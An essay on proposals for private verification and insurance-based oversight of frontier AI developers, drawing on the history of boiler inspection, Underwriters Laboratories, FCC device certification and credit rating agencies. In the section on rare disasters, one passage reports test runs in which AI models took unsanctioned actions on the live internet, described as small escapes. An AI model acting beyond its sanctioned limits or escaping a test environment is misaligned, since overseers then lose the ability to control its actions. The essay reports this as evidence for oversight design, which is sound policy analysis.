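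Ball wants to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient verifier. Under Ball's proposal, if the commission revokes a verifier's licence for negligence, every developer it certified loses protection at once, which gives developers a reason to avoid a verifier with a poor reputation. The Hyperdimensional account gives a hypothetical example in which a verifier quietly lets one developer skip an expensive fix for a known security flaw, and attackers then steal the data of hundreds of millions of users. The verifier loses its licence, and a second developer that did nothing wrong has to find a new verifier. The rule might also make the commission reluctant to act, since revoking a popular verifier's licence could remove protection from most of the industry.

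Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, has turned the idea into model legislation for independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom also wants certification to be voluntary. Its version is closer to Hadfield and Clark's in that the government sets the outcomes and the IVOs work out the technical criteria. A state can choose what to offer in return for certification, from a seal of approval to protection in court.

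| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | Fathom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No |
| Who sets the goals? | Government | Mostly the private bodies, with a focus on injury and property loss | Government |
| Can the verifier fine a developer? | Yes | No, but it can withdraw certification | No, but it can withdraw certification |
| What does a developer gain in court? | Nothing specified | Protection from claims over users' misuse | Whatever the state decides to offer |

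The difference over fines is important. Scholl points out in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that an IVO's only serious penalty under Fathom's model cuts off its own income. A verifier that can fine a client for a small breach does not have to choose between ignoring the breach and losing the client. But a developer that resents a fine can move to a more lenient regulator, and Hadfield and Clark want switching to be easy.

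Another weakness of the voluntary schemes is that a developer will join only if the benefit outweighs the trouble. Leicht observes in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that Ball's plan needs the threat of lawsuits to stay severe, which discourages other reforms of liability law. A developer that expected to win its cases, or planned to do something no verifier would approve, could stay out.

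### Developers would choose their referee

Developers that can choose their verifier have a reason to look for a lenient one, and verifiers that want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, compares this to the credit rating agencies, which competed for business from the firms whose securities they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. He argues that liability protection makes the conflict worse because it gives developers a reason to do only what earns the protection, whereas the threat of lawsuits from victims gives them a reason to reduce any risk they can reduce cheaply.

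Supporters reply that the government can revoke the licence of a lenient verifier. Hadfield and Clark expect rival verifiers to expose one another's cheating, and think a government can watch five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies. Weil answers that catching a lenient verifier requires a public body that can second-guess technical judgements and stand up to powerful companies. If the government had such a body, he says, it would have much less reason to outsource the checking.

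Weil seems right about the skill that re-inspection requires, but less so about the amount of work. An agency that repeats 8 percent of the checks needs fewer experts than one that does them all. But at the frontier the reduction is smaller than one would expect from Hadfield and Clark's numbers, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. A government that would have to oversee five verifiers might as well oversee six developers directly.

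Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still need more technical experts of their own, and money to pay them. They blame the failures of the rating agencies and of Boeing's 737 MAX partly on governments that neglected their oversight. A workshop of 33 experts on regulatory markets came to a similar view in Toronto in April 2024. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, governments need clearer goals for safe AI and stronger technical expertise before they can oversee private regulators. The scheme therefore narrows the knowledge gap that governments have to close but does not eliminate it.

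### Speed and cost would win over safety

Scholl, a policy analyst, expects verifiers to apply the minimum rules the government allows and to compete for clients on speed and price. Hadfield and Clark agree that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency rather than quality. In their scheme, the licence keeps quality up because a regulator has to show that it achieves the outcomes the government sets. So they disagree with Scholl about whether a government can measure those outcomes well enough to notice when quality falls.

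Scholl's other complaint is that penalties arrive too late. He notes that the rating agencies could expect punishment only after a decade or so, and never on a scale that threatened their survival. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, losing $50 million of business in ten years is equivalent to losing about $19 million today. Under the honesty condition, the chance of exposure needed to keep the verifier honest then rises from 4 percent to more than 10 percent. Managers who expect to leave before the loss occurs may not care about it at all.

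Reputation is one possible counterweight. Ball expects developers to value a credible certificate because they want to sell to banks, hospitals and other cautious customers. This incentive could work well for harms that fall on the customer, such as leaked data, but the argument is less convincing when a model harms someone else, for example by breaking into the network of a company that never bought it. Scholl suggests that some buyers might even prefer a lightly checked model if they see light checks as a sign that the developer is concentrating on useful features.

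A government could assign verifiers at random, so that no developer could shop for a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. It would end competition for clients, but a government could still reward good work by assigning more cases to verifiers whose reports hold up under re-inspection. Officials would then again need to be able to tell good work from bad.

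### Too few developers, and disasters too rare to count

A market of competing regulators needs enough companies to regulate. Hadfield and Clark admit that if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, it will be hard to sustain several regulators that each have more than one client and a real fear of losing business.

A small market also makes leniency more tempting. Suppose a verifier has n clients of equal value and knows that a strict report will drive one of them away. Leniency keeps that client, while exposure would lose the verifier all n, so it stays honest only if the chance of exposure, q, is at least 1/n. That threshold is 10 percent with ten clients and 50 percent with two, and no realistic programme of re-inspection could reach 50 percent.

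Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share and rules that make it easier to switch verifiers. Easier switching could backfire, though, because it makes a client's threat to leave more credible. A global market would add some clients, and Ball thinks that verifiers could also serve start-ups that build products on top of frontier models. This would help a verifier survive financially, but a firm does not learn how to test a frontier model for help with biological weapons by checking customer-service chatbots.

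The rarity of catastrophes is a harder problem for licensing by outcome. A government can compare regulators by counting their clients' car crashes, but biological attacks and losses of control over a model are too rare to compare this way. If five developers each went ten years without a catastrophe, their record would still be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a yearly risk of nearly 6 percent per developer. A dangerously bad verifier could therefore have the same record as a good one for a decade.

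The bioweapon example relies on an expert group because there are no attacks to count, so the experts would judge a verifier by its methods and test results. That is sensible, but it means that for the worst risks the government could not set a goal and leave the rest to the market. A regulatory market for those risks comes close to an expert agency that hires contractors.

A licensing body would have more evidence if it also counted near misses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an August 2026 AISI report that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. Events that common are easy to compare across verifiers. But developers would have to report them honestly, and it is unclear how well a small escape in a test predicts a catastrophe.

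### Insurers as verifiers

Weil would keep private verification but give the job to insurers, who would have to pay when it goes wrong. Under his proposal, frontier developers would have to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay their claims, neither of which takes much knowledge of AI. Insurers would assess each developer, using their own experts or an independent evaluator, and could make safety measures a condition of the policy. Policies would be annual, and a large change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), would trigger a new assessment.

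The main attraction is that an insurer can lose money from a lax assessment even if nobody exposes it. Whether that risk outweighs the gain from leniency depends on how much the policy covers. Suppose that leniency earns an insurer the same $2 million as before but raises the chance of a very large claim by one percentage point. If the policy covers up to $300 million, the expected cost of leniency is $3 million, and the insurer does better to be careful. With a limit of $50 million, the expected cost falls to $500,000, which is less than the insurer gains from leniency.

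Cristian Trout offers some historical support in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), though he works for a company that sells AI insurance and so has an interest in the conclusion. He reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated roughly one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be about right, while the latest government report at the time estimated one per 20,000. He also credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with helping to halve workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after laws had made employers clearly liable for accidents.

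Cyber insurance has a less encouraging record. CSIS describes a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two critics of relying on insurers as regulators, which found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and set shallow security requirements. By paying ransoms, insurers may also have helped to finance the criminals. Trout acknowledges that an insurer can sometimes save more by hiring lawyers than by preventing harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. He thinks cyber insurers have improved recently, now that they scan clients' systems continuously, but he wants laws on transparency and clearer liability to keep them focused on preventing harm.

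### Insurers' retreat from AI

Many insurers are now trying to avoid AI risk altogether. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that by April 2026 American state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. One proposed by W.R. Berkley would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover merely because someone suing it mentioned AI. The CSIS research, which Fathom sponsored, recommends licensing IVOs.

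Insurers are cautious because they normally rely on most clients not suffering a loss at the same time, and a fault in one widely used model could harm thousands of companies at once. They also cannot see how a client uses AI. But the exclusions do not show that insurers could never cover AI. AIG has permission to use an exclusion but says it has no current plans to do so, and some specialist insurers have begun to offer AI cover. CSIS also cites two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect fears about insurability to prove exaggerated.

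Most of these exclusions concern businesses that use AI, not the developers Weil's proposal addresses, but insurance for developers is also scarce. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and specialist insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per client. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case and, according to CSIS, is paying it from its own balance sheet.

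Weil replies that insurers have covered new technologies before, including satellites and nuclear reactors, without a history of losses to go on, and that they can charge more when they are unsure. Higher premiums would then give developers a reason to make their systems easier to assess. If a developer could not afford the premium, Weil would count that as the insurance requirement working. This is reasonable when the premium is high because the AI system is dangerous, but it might be high only because the insurer knows too little about the system. And if no insurer offered enough cover at any price, a legal requirement to buy it would amount to a ban.

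A large developer might respond by setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Trout thinks a captive would be a poor check because it is not independent. He would prefer the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that they own together and that no single company controls. As a last resort, if they refused, the government could require cover and push insurers to form a joint company to provide it. A mutual would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety, but it would also put the developers in charge of their own verifier, and with so few members they might agree to be lenient with one another.

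Insurance and IVOs are less opposed than Weil's title suggests. CSIS argues that insurers need verifiers because they cannot see into clients' AI systems, and Weil expects insurers to hire outside evaluators. The same evaluator could work under either scheme, but in Weil's its client would be the insurer, which loses money if the assessment is too lenient, rather than the developer, which wants a good result.

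But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit or when it goes bankrupt. An insurer with $300 million at stake loses the same amount whether the damage is $300 million or $300 billion, so it has no additional financial reason to prevent the larger disaster. Trout is more optimistic because he thinks insurers with a large stake in rare disasters invest heavily in understanding them. His nuclear example supports this, though the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and under one federal regulator.

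Several proposals address the risks above the limit. Weil suggests that all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn a regular return but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. A developer might have to issue them as a condition of its licence. A July 2026 report by insurers and researchers, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI, outlines about $500 million of private cover, with an industry fund in the low tens of billions above it. Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, hundreds of times more than such a fund could pay. He would therefore keep targeted public oversight for risks that premiums do not reflect, including the most extreme dangers of frontier AI.

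## Boilers, electrical goods and radio equipment

Insurers began inspecting dangerous machinery in the mid-nineteenth century, starting with steam boilers. A boiler heats water in a closed metal vessel, which bursts if the steam pressure exceeds what the metal can hold. American factories, sawmills and steamboats relied on boilers, and Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* puts the rate of explosions in the 1850s at almost one every four days. Most people dismissed the explosions as acts of God.

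### From research to a pressure test

In 1824 members of the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines from steamboats. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the session was nearly over and they had almost no information about boilers, so the resolution died. Craftsmen and inventors in Philadelphia founded the Franklin Institute the same year, and in the 1830s the US Treasury paid it to find out why boilers exploded.

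The Franklin Institute published its first report on the experiments in 1836. Its researchers built a small boiler with glass windows to watch the water, and measured how iron and copper weaken when hot. They rejected a popular theory that overheated boilers produce an explosive gas, and blamed explosions on ordinary faults such as excess pressure and low water.

Congress passed a steamboat inspection law in 1838, after explosions had killed more than 2,000 Americans. The law required owners to pay for inspections but gave inspectors no standard to apply. A stricter law in 1852 capped steam pressure and required a yearly test with water at one and a half times the working pressure. It also assigned inspections to salaried government inspectors.

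*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of steamboat safety, found that the 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first, while the 1838 law did not. The difference suggests that inspectors need something definite to measure, although the 1852 law also changed who paid them. The study also found that travel had grown steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning, and that the government's research may have done more for safety than its rules.

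### An insurer that inspected what it insured

The steamboat laws did not cover factory boilers. In England, steam users in Manchester started an inspection service in 1855, after a disastrous explosion, that did not pay for losses. A company founded in 1859 was the first to add insurance to inspection, as Fitch recounts in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper from about 1916. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination to the United States in 1866, a year after a boiler explosion on the steamer Sultana killed more than 1,800 people.

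Hartford's early customers paid between 1 and 1.5 percent of the insured amount each year. A factory with two boilers and $4,000 of cover might pay $40. Inspection took about half of all premiums, which suggests that it prevented losses. Fitch warned that an insurer that cut inspection spending too far risked a disproportionate rise in claims.

In January 1871 the inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, according to a report reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). For 1915, Fitch reports 178,992 defects, 22,077 of them dangerous. The dangerous share fell from 38 percent to 12 percent, perhaps because boilers had improved, though one month is a small sample and the definition of "dangerous" may have changed. If only one in a hundred of the dangerous defects found in 1915 would otherwise have caused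 an explosion, inspectors prevented about 220 explosions that year.

Hartford's financial interest in safety was limited. Its early policies covered property but not injuries, and until a few years before Fitch wrote, insurers considered about $5,000 per boiler a proper amount of cover. In 1905 an explosion and fire at Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and destroyed about $250,000 of property. But explosions that killed workers usually wrecked the boiler too, so an insurer that covered only property still had a reason to protect workers.

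### The boiler code and the fall in deaths

Engineers traced the Brockton explosion to a crack inside a riveted seam, where an inspector could not see it. The remedy was a better kind of seam, which required rules on how to build boilers. A five-person Board of Boiler Rules drafted a short set of rules for Massachusetts, which included a limit of 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) produced a national code in 1914 and published it in 1915. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes opposition from manufacturers who disliked limits on pressure, from railway managers who wanted different inspection rules, and from engineers who found the code too complicated.

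The code had no legal force until a state adopted it, but nearly all states eventually did, at least in part. In 1919 the states' chief inspectors formed a National Board, which examines inspectors and grants them commissions. Some of these inspectors work for a state and others for insurers. In many states an insurer's inspector checks the boilers the company insures, and the state accepts the result. The inspector must still hold a state commission, which the state can withdraw.

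Hartford counted 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. By about 1910 the number had risen to roughly 500 explosions a year, largely because there were many more boilers. Between 1992 and 2001 the National Board counted 127 deaths from accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels, or about 13 a year. That was about 95 percent fewer deaths a year than in 1880, although the population had grown more than fivefold.

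Inspection was only one reason boiler explosions became less common. Steelmakers produced stronger and more consistent metal, welding replaced riveted seams, and automatic controls began to shut off the fire when the water ran low. Electric motors also replaced many steam engines. Public inspection could work too. Most railway locomotives had no insurance, and their accident record was very bad until the federal government began to regulate their design and inspection. Fitch saw a noticeable drop in explosions soon afterwards.

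Nobody can reliably separate the effect of inspection on the overall fall in explosions from that of better materials and design. Inspection probably prevented many explosions in any given year, but better materials and design probably account for more of the decline over a century. The two causes overlap, because inspectors learned which designs failed. Munich Re's *The history of HSB* reports that Hartford's standards quickly became the specifications for building and maintaining boilers, though Munich Re now owns the company and has a reason to present it favorably.

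### Underwriters Laboratories

Electricity brought a new fire hazard, and property insurers had to pay for much of the damage. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which wrote safety standards and tested products against them (*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026). The insurers who funded UL lost money when it passed a bad product. They no longer fund it, and manufacturers now pay for the tests, so UL works for the companies whose products it checks.

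A manufacturer that wants UL's mark on a toaster sends in samples. Engineers examine the construction, run the toaster until its temperature stops rising, and simulate faults such as a jammed lever. They may also apply 1,000 volts for a minute between the live parts and the metal case, and the toaster fails if the insulation breaks down. After approval, UL's inspectors visit the factory unannounced to compare new toasters with the approved design. A manufacturer that has switched to a cheaper part can lose the right to use the mark.

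Frontier models also change after testing, so Brundage and colleagues want continuous automated monitoring, plus a fresh review of the developer after any new release or serious incident.

Governments gave UL's work legal weight. From the early 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, accepted electrical equipment that a "Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory" had approved. The rule, as In Compliance Magazine quotes it, named UL and Factory Mutual, an insurers' laboratory, as examples and did not exclude others. But OSHA acknowledges that its provisions had required certification by one of those two, or at least implied such a requirement. Rival laboratories complained that they lost business as a result.

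In *Safety Testing or Certification of Certain Workplace Equipment and Materials* (1988), OSHA deleted the two laboratories' names from 23 provisions and set criteria that any laboratory could meet. UL received temporary recognition for five years and then had to apply for renewal (OSHA, 1995). A recognised laboratory must be able to test products and also carry out follow-up inspections (OSHA, *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants*). About thirty years after the change, there were 19 recognised organisations (Intertek, *30-Year Anniversary of NRTL Recognition*).

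There is little direct evidence on whether this competition lowered standards. A good study would compare fires and electric shocks from products approved by different laboratories, or from products approved before and after 1988. There is some reason for optimism because the laboratories test against published consensus standards, so none can attract clients by offering an easier voltage limit. A laboratory could still overlook a borderline result or inspect factories less carefully. OSHA audits the laboratories but does not routinely retest the products.

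### Private certification of radio equipment

Radio equipment provides more evidence on competition. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits the radio energy that phones, computers and other devices emit, partly to prevent interference. To get a device certified, a manufacturer hires a private laboratory to measure it and a private certification body to review the report and decide whether the device passes. Accreditation bodies assess whether both are competent. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2025) counts 39 certification bodies, 23 of them in the United States.

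Private bodies now process every certificate, though some devices need only a declaration from their supplier. FCC staff still review technologies for which test methods are not yet mature. They handled 1,202 such items in 2025, according to the FCC's second order under the same title (2026). Manufacturers made 46,402 applications for certification that year, according to tuzarapost's *Federal Communications Commission (FCC) Proposal Would End Chinese Labs' Role* (2026). If a government applied the same principle to frontier AI, its own experts would have to review most of the important tests, because few of those tests have mature methods.

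Competition moved most of the testing abroad. FCC chairman Brendan Carr blames a 2015 rule change that opened the market to laboratories in countries without reciprocal agreements, which allow each country's laboratories to test for the other. Price probably mattered too. Thubron's *The FCC wants to ban Chinese labs from certifying electronics* reports that basic tests cost about $400 to $1,300 in China and $3,000 to $4,000 in the United States. By 2026 a quarter of the 609 recognised laboratories were in mainland China, but they did 82 percent of the testing, according to Mondaq's *FCC Proposes New Geographic Limits On Equipment Testing* (2026).

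A low price does not prove that the testing is bad, since many Chinese laboratories are close to the factories and have lower costs. But in June 2026 the FCC's engineers found that 33 device registrations relied on identical test reports from SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, often for completely different products. SLG-CPC admitted submitting false reports and blamed poor internal review, according to the FCC's *In Latest 'Bad Labs' Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026). The devices had certificates, so the private reviewers had apparently missed the copying.

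Certification bodies also have to retest some of the products they approve. At a sampling rate of 5 percent, which the FCC mentions in its 2026 order, the chance of picking at least one of those 33 devices would be about 82 percent. But a device that met the limits would pass a retest even if its original report was false. A certification body also has little reason to look hard for mistakes in its own approvals. When the FCC created the system in 1998, it expected to shift staff from processing applications to enforcing the rules. In 2026 it was still promising a more active role in enforcement.

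### Who owns the laboratory

Until 2025 the FCC recognised laboratories on technical ability and ignored who owned them, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC bans 'bad labs' from certifying devices* (2025). In May 2025 it voted unanimously to bar any laboratory, certification body or accreditation body in which a foreign adversary or another listed entity holds a stake of 10 percent or more or has some other form of control. A hostile government could use a laboratory to approve insecure equipment or to steal designs, since laboratories often see new products months before they go on sale.

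By June 2026 the FCC had denied recognition to, or withdrawn it from, 23 laboratories because of their ownership or control. Several of the first laboratories affected objected. A state-owned one in Chongqing said that it met international standards and posed no threat, and another claimed that a German company controlled it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Testing Labs Oppose FCC Decertification* (2025). Technical competence did not settle the matter, because a competent laboratory can still pass secrets to its owner. An AI verifier with access to unreleased models would raise the same concern.

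On 29 October 2026 the FCC went further and voted to stop recognising laboratories in China and all other countries without a reciprocal agreement (The Straits Times, *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics*). The ban starts in December 2028, which gives other laboratories two years to expand. Devices certified before then can stay on sale without a retest, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing* (2026). Only about 4 percent of testing is done in the United States, so an immediate ban would have disrupted the electronics market.

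The FCC is also asking whether common ownership of laboratories and certification bodies creates a conflict of interest, according to The Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026). A certification body may be reluctant to reject a report from a laboratory with the same owner.

### Why boilers were a favourable case

| | Insured boilers | Workplace electrical goods | Certified radio devices |
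|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier? | The boiler's owner, by choosing an insurer | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Who pays it? | The owner, through the premium | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| What does it check against? | The insurer's standards, later the ASME code | Published consensus standards | The FCC's technical rules |
| Who checks the verifier? | At first nobody, later the states | OSHA | Accreditation bodies and the FCC |
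| Who bears the loss when it is wrong? | The insurer up to the policy limit, then the owner and victims | Mainly employers, workers and their insurers | Mainly buyers and people who suffer interference |

Boiler owners paid for their own inspections, as AI developers would under most proposals. But a lenient boiler inspector could cost the insurer that employed him money within months, even if nobody exposed him. Explosions were frequent enough for an insurer to learn from its claims which boilers were dangerous, and too obvious to hide. Inspectors could measure pressure and plate thickness, and a second inspector could repeat the measurements.

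Early electrical testing had similar advantages, since fires were common and the insurers that paid for the damage funded the laboratory. Radio limits are just as measurable, but a laboratory can invent the measurements, interference is hard to trace to a single device, and no insurer stands to lose much from a false report. That may be why the FCC's own staff had to find the copied reports.

Even where insurers lose money from accidents, they may not pay for enough research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to the high upfront cost of safety research, and Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) adds that competitors can copy an insurer's safety code. The boiler and electrical insurers avoided this problem in unusual ways. The Treasury had already paid for the Franklin Institute's experiments, and Hartford had no American competitor in boiler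 insurance until 1883, so it could keep most of the benefit of what it learned. Fire insurers shared the cost of UL. Trout expects AI insurers to cooperate too, because a catastrophe would be too large for one company to cover.

Fitch was less confident about catastrophes, even with fifty years of American boiler insurance to draw on. He thought nobody could predict when the worst explosions would happen or what they would cost, any more than they could predict an earthquake. He advised providing the best possible inspections.

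## Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit rating agencies and company auditors check firms for the benefit of outsiders, and American law has relied on both since the 1930s. In both industries, the firm being checked now hires the verifier. Investors bear most of the loss when a rating or an audit is wrong, whereas an insurer that passed a cracked boiler had to pay for at least some of the damage.

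### How ratings entered the law

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a credit rating is an opinion on how likely the borrower is to repay it. Moody's began selling ratings of railway bonds to investors in 1909. On the usual scale, triple-A is the safest grade and BBB is the lowest "investment grade". Bonds rated below BBB are called speculative, or "junk".

Bank regulators began relying on credit ratings after the bank failures of the early 1930s. According to Demos, an American think tank, they realised they could not evaluate the bonds of tens of thousands of companies and public bodies themselves. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency let banks value a bond at the price they had paid if it was rated BBB or better, but made them use the market price for anything lower. A 1936 rule barred banks from buying speculative bonds.

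In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, tied the capital that brokers must hold to the ratings of their bonds. To specify whose ratings counted, it recognised three agencies: Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch Ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress after the 2008 crisis, found that recognised agencies faced no further regulation for more than thirty years. Meanwhile, their ratings became more important in law. A 2001 banking rule required five times as much capital for a BBB security as for a triple-A one, so banks had a reason to want the higher rating even if they did not believe it.

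Investors originally paid for ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began to charge bond issuers. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the observation that this change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it hard to stop subscribers from sharing ratings. In early 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425 percent of a bond's value, or $212,500 for a $500 million bond.

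### How a mortgage deal got its ratings

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission followed one deal Citigroup arranged in 2006. The bank bought 4,499 mortgages, averaging about $210,000 each, from New Century, a lender specialising in subprime borrowers, who have weak credit records. It then sold bonds to be repaid from the borrowers' payments.

Citigroup divided the bonds into layers called tranches, and losses would hit the lowest tranche first. The top four tranches, worth $737 million or 78 percent of the deal, all had triple-A ratings. Below them were eleven middle tranches worth $196 million and a bottom tranche worth $13 million. Defaults that cost the pool 10 percent of its value would wipe out the bottom tranche and several of the middle ones, but the triple-A investors would lose nothing until losses passed about 22 percent.

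Moody's therefore had to decide how large that cushion should be. Its models took the issuer's data on each loan, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house price, and simulated the loan's performance in 1,250 possible futures. House prices rose by about 4 percent a year on average across these futures. Moody's did not review the individual loans, or even a sample of them.

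The lead analyst noticed that the pool resembled an earlier Citigroup deal and recommended the same cushion. Moody's then adjusted the cushion for some riskier types of loan, such as those where the borrower paid only interest at first. In deals like this, a committee of analysts and managers voted on the ratings. Moody's earned an estimated $208,000, and S&P, which also rated the deal, earned $135,000.

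Most of the middle tranches rated below triple-A went into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pooled such tranches and issued new bonds against them. Many of the new bonds were also rated triple-A. Michalek explains in *Statement of Richard Michalek* (2010) that his group at Moody's, which rated CDOs, took the existing ratings as inputs and did not re-examine the assets. If Moody's had rated a mortgage tranche too highly, the error carried over into the CDO's rating.

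### Shopping for a better rating

According to Michalek, before a bank applied for a rating, a banker would call a managing director at Moody's to ask informally whether the agency could rate the proposed deal. If the answer was encouraging, the bank applied, and over the next four to eight weeks an analyst tested the bank's financial model while a lawyer compared it with the contracts. A committee then gave the bank enough assurance about the rating to price the bonds, and another committee approved the final version.

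A bank that disliked the likely rating could change the deal or take it to another agency, and an agency earned most of its fee only if the bank used its rating. A lenient rating could reduce the interest paid on a deal. In the Citigroup deal, the lowest investment-grade tranche paid 1.50 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, while one of the triple-A tranches paid 0.06 points above it. If a lenient agency had let the bank move $10 million from the first to the second, the deal would have paid $144,000 less in interest each year. Over two years, that saving would have exceeded Moody's fee for the whole deal.

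Companies issuing ordinary bonds were less able to shop for a favorable rating than banks selling mortgage deals. Becker and Milbourn note that Moody's and S&P rate essentially every corporate bond sold to the American public, whether or not the issuer pays, because they can work from published accounts. In a mortgage deal, the bank held the loan data and could prevent an agency from rating the deal by withholding that data. Frontier AI is closer to the mortgage market in this respect, because a few developers hold most of the information a verifier would need.

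Michalek says that in 1999 and 2000 his group at Moody's could decline a deal it did not know how to assess, and that it mattered little whether S&P was rating the deal. The culture later changed. Froeba (2010), another former Moody's official, testified that while market share was at stake, "Moody's best answer could never be much better than its competitors' worst answers."

Some staff resisted. In a June 2005 email published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, an S&P employee warned that bending the criteria to win a deal put the whole company at risk. But the agencies had a strong financial incentive to win deals. The three largest agencies' combined annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, and most of the increase came from complex securities.

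### The downgrades

Moody's began mass downgrades of mortgage securities in July 2007, when national house prices had fallen by only 4 percent. These downgrades included three tranches of the Citigroup deal, which Moody's had rated less than a year earlier, and by 2008 it had downgraded all the deal's other tranches. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, and cut 73 percent to junk.

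The New York Times (2008) followed a Goldman Sachs deal backed by subprime borrowers' second mortgages. Moody's and S&P gave its safest slice a triple-A rating in August 2006. Moody's cut that slice to the lowest investment grade a year later, and to junk in December 2007.

A downgrade, however, is a revised forecast, not a loss. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig followed these mortgage securities to the end of 2013 and found that the triple-A ones had lost 2.3 percent on average. That is a large loss for bonds that investors had treated as almost riskless, and government support for banks and borrowers may have kept it down. The figure also leaves out CDOs, which did far worse. The agencies were badly wrong, but the share of downgrades exaggerates how many of the bonds became worthless.

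### What happened when a third agency grew

Many politicians and investors thought more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, whose share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch's share grew much more in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how ratings from Moody's and S&P changed in each, controlling for permanent differences between industries and for trends common to all of them.

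Ratings from the two older agencies rose where Fitch gained market share. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, a typical difference, the average company's rating was 0.19 steps higher, as if about one company in five had moved up a step. Comparing each company only with itself over time and controlling for its finances reduced the effect to about one company in nine, and it was only weakly statistically significant. Ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded.

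Where Fitch had a small market share, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment grade. The ratio was only 2.2 where Fitch had a large share, so S&P's ratings were much less useful there for predicting default. But only about 1 percent of the 18,651 observations ended in default, so the comparison depends on fewer than 200 cases.

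Becker and Milbourn tried to rule out other explanations. Fitch did not grow faster in industries where borrowing was booming. Ordinary accounting ratios predicted default just as well in industries where Fitch's share was high, so those industries were not simply harder to judge. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation protects, so the verifier in the honesty condition had less business to lose.

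However, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after allowing for industry characteristics that could not be observed in the earlier study. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt, found that ratings from Moody's and S&P were higher after Fitch gained share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did. The evidence that competition inflates ratings is therefore suggestive at best, but there is also little evidence that it improves them. Neither of the two studies of Fitch and corporate bonds covers mortgage securities, where shopping for ratings was easier.

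### Bad models or bad incentives?

The agencies blamed their forecasts. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* reports that S&P defended itself by saying it had not foreseen the housing downturn. Few others had foreseen it either, and many banks lost heavily on securities they had chosen to keep.

Moody's had built its models partly on years when borrowers repaid well, and gave little weight to a sharp national fall in house prices. CDO ratings were even more sensitive to such a fall. Suppose a CDO holds 100 mortgage tranches, each with a 5 percent chance of failing, and its top bonds are safe unless more than 20 fail. The chance of that is less than one in ten million if the failures are independent, but 5 percent if all the tranches fail together in the same housing crash. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that mortgage securities were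 highly correlated.

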